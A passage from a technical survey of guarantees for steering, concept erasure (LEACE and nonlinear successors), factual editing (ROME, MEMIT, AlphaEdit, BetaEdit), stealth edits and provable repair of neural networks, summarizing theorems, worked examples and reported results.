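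They tested this last idea on Qwen2 1.5B, with separate barriers for 14 categories of harm. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 22.8 percent of the test requests. A single barrier lowered this to 4.7 percent on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9 percent. With flat boundaries instead of curved ones, the rate for all 14 together was 2.9 percent, which supports using nonlinear barriers.

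The experiment is weaker evidence for modular specifications than it appears from these figures. The copyright barrier alone cut harmful answers across all 14 categories to 5.7 percent, so it seems to have learned something much broader than copyright. The steering was also very strong, because Tran and colleagues set α to 1 and κ to 0.01. If all 14 barriers have the same value, that κ makes B positive only when the value exceeds about 264, so a correction may aim far inside the region where every barrier is already satisfied. The reported figures cover only harmful answers, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

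Cheng and Amo Alonso argue that control also makes failures easier to interpret. When a steering vector fails to change the text, the push may have been too weak. With LiSeCo, the activation is guaranteed to satisfy the probe, so a failure means that the probe does not capture what drives the output. Developers can similarly use seL4's assumptions to decide where to look for defects. But those assumptions hold on most of the hardware seL4 supports, while the assumption behind a learned safe region failed in about half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma.

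In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that LiSeCo corrects each layer separately and ignores how a change at one layer affects the next. This can make the edits larger than necessary and degrade the text. Their method approximates each layer by a linear map, plans the corrections for all layers together, and adjusts each correction to the error that remains when the activation reaches that layer. They found that the best linear approximation to a layer is similar for different activations, so they can compute most of the plan in advance.

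They also derive worst-case bounds on how far the activation can end up from its target, allowing for errors in the linear approximation. These bounds account for how an edit passes through later layers, which LiSeCo's formula leaves out. But the target is still a value of the activation's dot product with a difference-of-means direction, and experiments have to test whether reaching it makes the text less toxic.

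## Erasing a concept from a representation: the LEACE theorem

LiSeCo and BarrierSteer control what a probe predicts from an activation, whereas concept erasure is meant to remove the information the probe uses. For example, an employer that uses a language model to turn résumés into vectors might want to remove gender from those vectors before another program ranks the applicants. An older method trains a probe for the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until new probes can't predict the concept, so the evidence that the method works is a series of tests. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) replaced the tests with a theorem that covers every linear classifier, including those nobody has trained.

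### What the theorem promises

Let X be the activation for a text drawn from some distribution, and let Z be the concept's label, such as 1 for a woman's biography and 0 for a man's. A linear classifier gives an activation x the score w·x + b. If w is zero, every text gets the same score, which can reflect the overall share of women but nothing about the particular text. Training picks w and b to minimize a loss, which measures how bad the predictions are. The theorem covers all convex losses, meaning those for which the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error and cross-entropy, two of the most common losses, are convex.

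X linearly guards the concept if no linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the label, because for entry i of the activation and class j,

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

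where Zⱼ is 1 for class j and 0 otherwise. The covariance is zero only if the class mean equals the overall mean.

For the main step of the proof, suppose both classes have mean activation m. Because the loss is convex in the score, a classifier's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class's average score. The score is linear, so the average score is w·m + b for both classes, and a constant guess of w·m + b would do at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting the best constant guess slightly along the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy. Equal means are therefore both necessary and sufficient to prevent a linear classifier from beating the best constant guess.

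### The smallest change that works

Replacing every activation with zero would make the means equal, but it would also destroy everything else. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE is the one that makes the means equal while moving activations least, in mean squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean activation and multiplies by W, which rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the result comes off x. With two classes, the formula simplifies to a shift along δ, the difference between the class means:

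r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X])] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit maps δ itself to zero, a kind of condition that AlphaEdit, a method for changing facts, uses to protect other knowledge.

Suppose one class has activations (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and the other has (1, 0) and (−1, −2), all equally likely. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting the second entry to zero would make the means equal, but it would move the activations by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, so both classes end up at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The mean squared distance is then only 1, because LEACE keeps the part of the second entry that the first one predicts.

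To erase part of speech from a layer of BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the concept readable. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. A measure of how much that accuracy differed between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier to the edited vectors raised it to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because LEACE equalizes the average vectors for all men and all women, but not the averages for men and women within a single profession, such as nursing.

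Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can damage other concepts. According to *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), any linear edit that removes one feature and fully preserves another must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two features' directions. That factor is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. LEACE minimizes the average change instead, so it can remove part of the second feature along with the first. Separating the concepts before erasure can help. When Pont and Garth (2026) did this with existing erasure methods in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by an average of 22 points, with similar leakage of the erased concept.

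### Four points that LEACE leaves unchanged

After LEACE, a nonlinear function of the activations may still recover the concept exactly. Suppose class A lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class B at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally likely. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, so multiplying them identifies the class with certainty.

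The theorem still holds here. If the coordinates are u and v, class A is labeled 1 and class B is labeled −1, and each point gets the score c(u + v), then the mean squared error is 1 + 2c². This is smallest when c is zero, which makes the score a constant guess. A small positive c reduces the error at (1, 1) but increases it slightly more at (−1, −1). However, accuracy is not a convex loss, and a linear rule can beat a constant guess on accuracy. Assigning a point to class A when u + v is above 1 classifies three of the four points correctly, while a constant guess gets two right.

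A neural network can also find the class without multiplying. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. A single layer with four of them can compute

ReLU(u + v) + ReLU(−u − v) − ReLU(u − v) − ReLU(v − u),

which is 2 for class A and −2 for class B. After that layer, a linear classifier can read the concept again.

The guarantee depends on the data as well as the classifier. If 90 percent of class A were later at (1, 1), the mean of class A would be (0.8, 0.8). A linear classifier would then beat a constant guess even after an edit fitted to the original four points, because that edit leaves every point unchanged.

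### How the concept comes back inside a model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to a network that takes in images and brightness measurements of galaxies. After the first of its twelve blocks, a linear probe could predict how spread out a galaxy looked with an R² of 0.903, meaning it explained about 90 percent of the variation. LEACE cut the R² to zero, but it was back at 0.909 immediately after the next attention step. The theorem covered only the average over all tokens, whereas attention combines individual tokens using weights that depend on their content. The erasure still lowered the R² of a later probe for redshift, a proxy for distance, from 0.918 to 0.865, about five times the drop from a control edit.

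In a language model, erasing gender at one token leaves it at the others, so the next attention layer could copy it back from a name or a pronoun. Concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues' method for whole models, therefore applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edit for the first layer, run the edited activations through that layer, and then fit the next edit, so each edit is fitted to the activations it will receive.

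Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. Scrubbing with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions made no difference. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech. But some of the increase may come from damage to other information. SAL, an older method that also makes the class means equal, raised the loss to 3.24, so two edits with the same guarantee can do very different amounts of harm. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

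Belrose and colleagues left testing narrower concepts and checking whether scrubbing changes behavior as intended to future work. They also asked whether a model could learn during training to get around such an edit by storing the concept nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found evidence that it can. They trained a vision model to classify birds while LEACE erased the background, land or water, at layer 9. At that layer, a new linear probe for the background scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The two backgrounds had the same mean activation but spread out in different directions, much like the four-point example, where class A lies along one diagonal and class B along the other.

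Fel and colleagues trained a small artificial network, refitting a linear erasure at least every ten steps. Linear probes found almost no trace of the erased feature, yet the network reached 80 percent accuracy, while without the feature it could have reached at most 65 percent. A nonlinear probe could already read the feature right after the first erasure, so training only had to strengthen this nonlinear encoding and teach the network to use it.

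### Erasure that no classifier can undo

Stopping every possible classifier requires the edited activation X′ to be statistically independent of the concept. Independence means that their mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other in bits, is zero. A constant output achieves this but keeps nothing useful. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive:

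I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z).

The left side is the information the edited activation keeps about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty that remains about the original once the concept is known.

In the four-point example, specifying a point takes 2 bits, or 1 bit if the class is already known, so perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit. Deleting the second coordinate reaches this limit. It leaves the first coordinate unchanged, and each class then has one point at 1 and one at −1, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

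The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible activations and that none occurs in more than one class. The paper's method reaches the limit when the classes have the same list of probabilities, in any order, as they do here. For other distributions it uses a randomized edit, which erases the concept perfectly but kept less information than the limit allows in tests on artificial data. In the same tests, LEACE kept much more information but leaked the concept. With real embeddings, the method has to estimate the distributions from samples, so the proof no longer guarantees zero leakage.

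Perfect erasure also limits accuracy on any task related to the concept. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 10 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men are nurses. After perfect erasure of gender, any classifier must label the same share of each group as nurses. A classifier that labels 6 percent of each group as nurses mislabels at least 4 percent of each group, and no other share gives a lower average error rate.

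### Matching whole distributions

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form. Later methods aim only to stop the nonlinear probes that people actually train from distinguishing the classes.

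Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this by matching the whole distribution of each class instead of only its mean. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimizes

D = avg k(a, a′) + avg k(b, b′) − 2 avg k(a, b),

where a and a′ come from one class, b and b′ from the other, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) measures how close two points are. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the four points, with σ² = 2, it is 0.40 even though the means are equal, and deleting the second coordinate brings it to zero.

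The best version applies a form of LEACE first, because approximately matching distributions can leave a small difference in means that a linear probe would detect. The table gives results for BERT's vectors of biographies. KRaM is an earlier nonlinear method.

| Method | Probe accuracy for gender (%) | Accuracy for profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
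| LEOPARD with LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD with LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Chance | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Guarding against nonlinear probes therefore lowered accuracy on professions by at least 14 points, compared with 2 points for LEACE's linear guarantee. The loss varies with the data. When Saillenfest and Lemberger erased race from vectors of tweets, KRaM lowered probe accuracy from 88.0 to 53.7 percent and sentiment accuracy by only about 2 points, outperforming LEOPARD on both measures.

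Unlike LEACE's theorem, these figures depend on which probes the researchers tried. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026) tried several nonlinear probes and reported the result from the most accurate one. Even with the best earlier method they tested, a probe could still predict gender from BERT's vectors of biographies with accuracy 8 points above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured only 3 points above chance for KRaM, one of the methods tested. The two teams' setups differed, but a developer who relied on the lower figure could underestimate how much gender information remains.

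Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, brought the probes close to chance in every setting. It minimizes a measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence. However, the optimizer estimates this measure from a sample, and the method lost more of the useful information when they skewed that sample. According to *MANCE* (2026), Obliviator can also change the number of dimensions, so the edited vector may not fit back into the model. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off than Obliviator's and proves guarantees for nonlinear erasure. Those guarantees depend on conditions on the whole population of data, and a developer has only a sample of it.

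### When the guarantee reaches an output

LEACE is most useful to a developer who controls what reads the edited activation. If the employer's ranking program is a linear formula, Belrose and colleagues' theorem also implies that men and women get the same average score, whatever weights the formula uses. This guarantee covers the program's output and requires only that the applicants come from the distribution used to fit the edit. It does not extend to a shortlist of everyone who scores above a cutoff, because a cutoff is nonlinear. In the four-point example, the score u + v averages zero in both classes, but only members of class A score above 1.

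Inside a language model, the theorem still holds for the edited activation, given linear classifiers and data like that used to fit the edit. It does not establish whether the model will stop using the concept when it generates text.

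## AlphaEdit: changing facts while leaving other knowledge untouched

Factual editing puts new information into a model's weights, whereas concept erasure removes information from activations. If a model names a company's former chief executive as the current one, for example, a developer can use factual editing to correct that one answer. AlphaEdit, a widely used method, comes with a proof that the correction leaves other stored facts exactly as they were.

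### A layer as a table of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a small network that processes one token position at a time. The first half of this network turns the activation into a longer vector k, and the second half multiplies k by a weight matrix W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the residual stream. Researchers who edit facts treat W as a lookup table. The key k encodes a subject and a relation, such as the Eiffel Tower and its location, and the value v encodes the answer, Paris. To change the answer, they search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then alter W so that k returns v*.

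ROME, from 2022, does this for one fact at a time. In its simplest form, it adds

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

to W. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and W is (2, 1). The fact to change has key (1, 1), so its value is 3, and the editor wants 8. The formula adds (2.5, 2.5), and the new W, (4.5, 3.5), returns 8 as intended. But if another fact has key (1, 0), its value rises from 2 to 4.5.

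ROME's successor, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once. It also takes a sample of facts to preserve and looks for the Δ with the smallest total error on the new and preserved facts together. This compromise usually leaves some error on both.

### The invariant

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a strict condition. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the preserved facts, which they estimate from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, and let V₀ = WK₀ be their values. If ΔK₀ = 0, then

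(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀,

so every preserved key returns the same value as before. To enforce this, AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction that the preserved keys occupy. If (1, 0) is the only preserved key in the example, P sets the first entry of the change to zero. The editor then adds (0, 5), which gives W = (2, 6). The edited key returns 8 and the preserved key still returns 2. (The full method also penalizes large changes, so the edited value would end up slightly below 8.)

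This guarantee would extend to the model's answer, unlike the one for a steering vector. If a prompt produces only preserved keys in the edited layers, the later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the answer cannot change. The invariant also still holds after further edits, because adding two changes that satisfy it produces a change that does too.

Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time, with CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 98.9 percent of the edited facts, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. They also measured specificity by asking about related subjects that the edits should not affect. The correct answer was the more probable one for 89.5 percent of these questions before editing and 67.9 percent afterwards, compared with 51.6 percent after editing with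 MEMIT. AlphaEdit therefore preserved more than MEMIT did, but it still changed a good deal of other knowledge.

### Why no real edit satisfies the condition

If ΔK₀ = 0, then Δ also maps every weighted sum of the preserved keys to zero. This makes the guarantee broader but leaves less room for edits. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a key has 8,960 entries, and 100,000 keys usually point in so many directions that every possible key is a weighted sum of them. K₀ then has full rank, and only Δ = 0 satisfies the invariant. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) identifies this as the reason the guarantee fails in practice.

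AlphaEdit avoids the problem by approximating. It computes the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how strongly the preserved keys use each direction, and treats the small ones as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, while *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) gives it as 0.02 in the released code.

Suppose the example has a second preserved key, (0, 0.1). The eigenvalues are now 1 and 0.01. Since 0.01 is below the cutoff of 0.02, AlphaEdit still allows changes along the second direction. The weight change of size 5 shifts the second key's value by 5 × √0.01 = 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. A cutoff below 0.01 would protect both keys but make the edit impossible.

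A weaker guarantee still holds. With cutoff τ, the total shift in the preserved values is at most √τ times the size of the total weight change, or about 0.14 times when τ is 0.02. This bound is useful only if the total weight change stays small. For 2,000 edits of size 5 along directions with eigenvalue 0.01, the shift would be 1,000 if all the changes pointed the same way and about 22 if they were all perpendicular to one another.

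Liu, Liu and Li call this shift knowledge leakage. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew over the course of 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's, although MEMIT has no projection.

AlphaEdit may work mainly because of its penalty on large changes, not its projection. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, at the default cutoff, the projection removes only a few dozen directions and is almost the identity matrix, so it barely alters the edit. When they switched it off and kept the penalty, edit success and specificity stayed nearly the same over most of the range they tested. When they weakened the penalty, performance collapsed. A stricter cutoff improved specificity, but many more edits failed because the removed directions also carried information the edits needed. Most of the protection therefore came from the penalty, which has no guarantee comparable to the proof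 for the projection.

### Ten thousand edits

Because the null space is only approximate, BetaEdit restores a penalty on leakage, as in MEMIT. It also adds previously edited facts to the protected set and recomputes the projection periodically, for example every 1,000 edits. Liu, Liu and Li prove that taking earlier edits into account keeps the total weight change smaller if no two edits push the weights in opposing directions. By the bound above, a smaller total change also reduces the upper limit on leakage.

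They then edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact questions for which the intended answer was the model's most probable one. All three methods accounted for earlier edits.

| Method | Edited facts, after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Unrelated facts, after 300 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
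| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 21.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 19.0 | 15.1 | 10.2 |

BetaEdit was the only one of the three still working after 10,000 edits, but by then the model had lost more than half of its accuracy on unrelated facts. The method also relies on each edit having its own subject. When Liu, Liu and Li attached edits to the last word of the prompt, which many prompts share, the success rate on Llama fell to 54.7 percent after 300 edits and zero after 2,000, even when the method accounted for earlier edits.

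Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success on Llama 3 8B fell from 99 to 49 percent. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, which a broken model would achieve about half the time by chance. Their 49 percent and the zero in the table may therefore reflect the same failure.

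Their results after that point are harder to explain. Llama recovered to 69 percent at 10,000 edits. GPT-J, an older model, fell from 99.8 to 48 percent and then rose to 98 percent. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this recovery was real. The drop itself may be an artifact, since Liu, Liu and Li measured 95.9 percent for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are structured differently.

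Combining edits from several organizations can break the invariant even when each edit satisfies it. Sugawara and Okada studied a merging rule that multiplies each update by a matrix M before adding them. The merged update then acts on Mk instead of the key k, and Mk may lie outside the protected directions. With Δ = (0, 5), a matrix that turns the preserved key (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1) shifts that key's value by 0.5. When they merged ten sets of 500 edits in GPT-2 XL, 14 percent of the combined update, measured by its length, fell outside the null space. Edit success was 79.7 percent, compared with 97.1 percent when one editor made all the changes.

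Plain averaging kept the invariant but weakened every edit, and success fell to 31 percent. Sugawara and Okada derived a merging rule that matches AlphaEdit's formula. It gives exactly the same result as a single editor if every organization computes its update once from the same state of the model. Edits to several layers violate that condition, but the rule still kept the update inside the null space and achieved 94.7 percent success.

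### What the standard tests leave out

Suresh and Hariharan noticed that their edited models wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores matched the original results. They could not determine whether the editing or a bug in the released code caused this. The main CounterFact tests can miss incoherent text because they only compare the probabilities of two given answers and don't require the model to write anything.

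In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much such scoring matters. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets, and used six methods, including ROME and MEMIT but not AlphaEdit, to correct models' wrong answers. With one edit at a time, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 38.5 percent of the questions correctly after editing, whereas earlier work had reported success rates of about 96 percent.

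Much of this gap comes from teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the next one. Models don't get this help in ordinary use. A model asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married might begin with "Carlos". The evaluator replaces this with the correct first name, "Horacio", and gives the model partial credit if it then predicts "Coppola". Harder questions explain little of the gap, because the same methods still averaged about 96 percent on QAEdit under the usual scoring.

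The usual scoring also ignores any output beyond the length of the correct answer. One edited model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, a judge model accepted 70.4 percent of answers when they were cut to the correct length, and 52.9 percent when the edited model's output ran to its own stopping point. The corrections also did not last. After 1,000 successive edits, the six methods averaged about 10 percent, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2 percent or less on every model.

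The usual test therefore specifies something like "given the correct answer so far, the model predicts the next token correctly, up to the answer's length". A method can meet this specification almost perfectly and still fail the requirement developers care about, that the model answers the question correctly.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that the usual test also omits negated prompts. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The test gives the model "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and checks for "English". They added "not" to the end of the prompt, which should make "English" a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama 3 8B completed with the new answer after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits.

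| Dataset | Original prompt | Prompt ending in "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 |

The other eight methods showed a similar pattern. Editing in the opposite statement, that her mother tongue is not English, also made little difference. On Multi-CounterFact, AlphaEdit models edited this way still gave the "not" answer to 83 percent of the ordinary prompts.

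This happens partly because these methods change what W returns for the key at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so it computes that key before it reaches "is" or "is not". Both prompts therefore produce the same key, and the edit changes W's output equally for both. Only later computation can distinguish the prompts, as it may have done on Wiki-Counterfact. Preserving more keys would not help, because the key to protect is the same as the key to change.

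Some of the effect may come from the models' general difficulty with negation. To separate that from the effect of editing, researchers would need to give an unedited model the same kind of prompt about facts it already knows. But the models also did poorly when Liu, Xu and colleagues asked whether the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with AlphaEdit, completed 86 percent of Multi-CounterFact prompts with the new answer but judged only 31 percent of the new facts to be true, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing.

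The usual tests contain only prompts where the new answer is correct, so a model that output "English" after every mention of Darrieux would pass them. A better specification would include prompts where the new answer is wrong.

### A bound on how often an edit fires

In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aim to change a model's response to only one prompt, called the trigger. They build a detector neuron that fires when the activation at the end of a prompt is very close to the trigger's. The layer then adds a vector that produces the corrected answer.

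Their theorem limits how often other prompts can fire the detector. If a developer draws a prompt at random from a fixed distribution, the probability p that it fires is at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2),

where n is the intrinsic dimension, a measure of how well separated the activations are. Sutton and colleagues define n as −1 − log₂ q, where q is the probability that two random prompts have activations within a certain distance of each other. Substituting this into the formula gives p ≤ √q.

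If a random prompt fires the detector with probability p, two independent random prompts both fire it with probability p². When both fire it, both activations are close to the trigger and therefore close to each other. Two random prompts have activations that close with probability q, so p² cannot exceed q. For example, if one pair in a million is that close, at most one prompt in a thousand fires the detector.

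One version of the method places the detectors in a new block. A prompt that fires none of them passes through the block unchanged, so the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without the edit, and the guarantee extends to the model's output. The other version overwrites an existing neuron, and losing that neuron can change answers even when the detector does not fire.

The theorem assumes that the trigger is fixed and that prompts come independently from one distribution, so it does not cover a user who searches for prompts that fire the detector. It also allows some failures, unlike a proof that covers every input in a region. Developers have to estimate q from a sample. Sutton and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, and it may differ for the prompts a model receives in real use. The bound covers only the activation at the end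 of the prompt, but the new block runs at every token, including generated ones.

The limit also weakens as edits accumulate. If 1,000 detectors each fire on at most one prompt in a thousand, every prompt could trigger one of them without violating the theorem. In practice, Sutton and colleagues put up to 4,000 corrections in one block and measured extremely low false-positive rates, except for some interference between edits in the early layers of one model.

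A stealth edit is this precise because it is meant to correct only a single prompt, so a user who rewords the question may still get the old answer. AlphaEdit is also meant to work on paraphrases, and in Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 it made the new answer more probable for 94 percent of them.

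## Provable editing: weight changes that satisfy a formal specification

AlphaEdit's condition limits what one layer returns for certain keys. Provable editing limits the network's final output for every input in a stated region, so its guarantee is closer to the sorting function's contract. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, define the task for a network N with weights θ, an input region P and an output region Q. The editor looks for new weights θ′ that make the change ‖θ′ − θ‖ as small as possible while ensuring that

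N(x; θ′) is in Q for every x in P.

P and Q are polytopes, so a list of linear inequalities describes each of them.

Suppose a one-neuron network computes N(x) = w · ReLU(x), with w = 1, and the specification requires the output to be at most 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. Over that range the graph is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end, and checking both ends is enough to prove the property for the whole range. The output is 0 at x = 0 and w at x = 1, so the smallest sufficient edit lowers w to 0.5. The edited network outputs 1.0 at x = 2, which is allowed because the specification only covers inputs from 0 to 1. Setting w to 0 would also satisfy the specification, but the network would be useless because it would output 0 for every input. Researchers minimize the weight change partly to avoid edits like that, but a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change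 in behavior on inputs the specification doesn't cover.

### Why exact checking is hard

A larger network's output can bend within a region of inputs, so it can be higher inside the region than at either end. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the output must stay at or below 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. After a repair based only on the endpoints, the output is 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, but 0.532 at 2.

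A bend occurs wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern violates the specification. But 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly, and nobody knows of such a method.

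The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take three inputs that should each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the condition "a or b or c". The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. To negate an input, replace a with 1 − a. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so the network also subtracts a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the network adds up m such conditions and subtracts these penalties, its output reaches m exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all the conditions at once. Anyone who could always check quickly whether the output stays below m could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind, and deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is a standard NP-complete problem.

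Editing adds the search for new weights to this problem. Tao, Nawas and colleagues note that editing remains NP-hard even if only one layer may change.

### Repairing one layer with two copies of the network

Part of the difficulty is that one weight controls two things. The unit ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 1 stays at zero until x reaches 1. Raising w to 2 makes the line steeper and also moves the bend to x = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two effects with a method called PRDNN, which keeps two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which units are on, and an editable copy computes the values. In the example, the unit now switches on at x = 1 whatever the editor does, and its output at x = 2 is 2w − 1. In general, if the editor changes one layer of the editable copy by Δ, the output is exactly

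N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ,

where Jₓ holds the slopes of the output with respect to that layer's weights. Every requirement on the output becomes a linear inequality in Δ. A linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, then finds the smallest Δ or proves that none exists.

Such a proof of impossibility applies only to the chosen layer of the two-copy network. Suppose the output at x = 0.8 must be at least 0.1. The frozen copy keeps the unit off at that input, so PRDNN would correctly report that no repair exists. In the ordinary network, however, setting w = 1.375 would meet the requirement.

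Freezing the bends also lets PRDNN repair whole regions. It cuts P into pieces at the bends and applies the specification at the corners of each piece. It checks both sides of a bend because the edited output can jump there. In the example, raising w to 2 makes the output jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to make SqueezeNet, an image classifier, correctly label 752 photographs that networks often get wrong. Their method, PRDNN, found a repair in seven of ten layers, timed out on one, and proved that no repair existed in the other two. They also required a handwritten-digit classifier to label every image correctly on 100 straight lines, each running from a clean digit to a foggy version of it. Accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5 to 62.4 percent, while accuracy on clean ones fell by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5 percent on the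 foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clean ones, but with other settings it lost 31. Neither fine-tuning run guaranteed correct labels for images on the lines that it had not sampled.

### A safety property over the whole input space

The number of pieces grows so quickly with the dimension of P that PRDNN is practical only for lines and flat slices. APRNN, the method of Tao, Nawas and colleagues, avoids counting the pieces and keeps a single copy of the network. It adds constraints that hold each unit in one state throughout P. For ReLU(wx − 1), requiring 1.5w − 1 ≥ 0 and 3w − 1 ≥ 0 keeps the unit on for all inputs from 1.5 to 3. The network is then linear on P, so checking the corners is enough. These constraints are stricter than the specification, so APRNN can fail even when a repair exists.

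One experiment used APRNN to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and chooses one of five advisories. Earlier researchers had written safety properties for it and found inputs that violated them. APRNN repaired the network on 24 small boxes of inputs. Outside those boxes, the repaired network also satisfied the properties at all 169,625 test points where the original had failed. But of the roughly 284 million points where the original had satisfied the properties, about 1.7 million (0.6 percent) now violated one.

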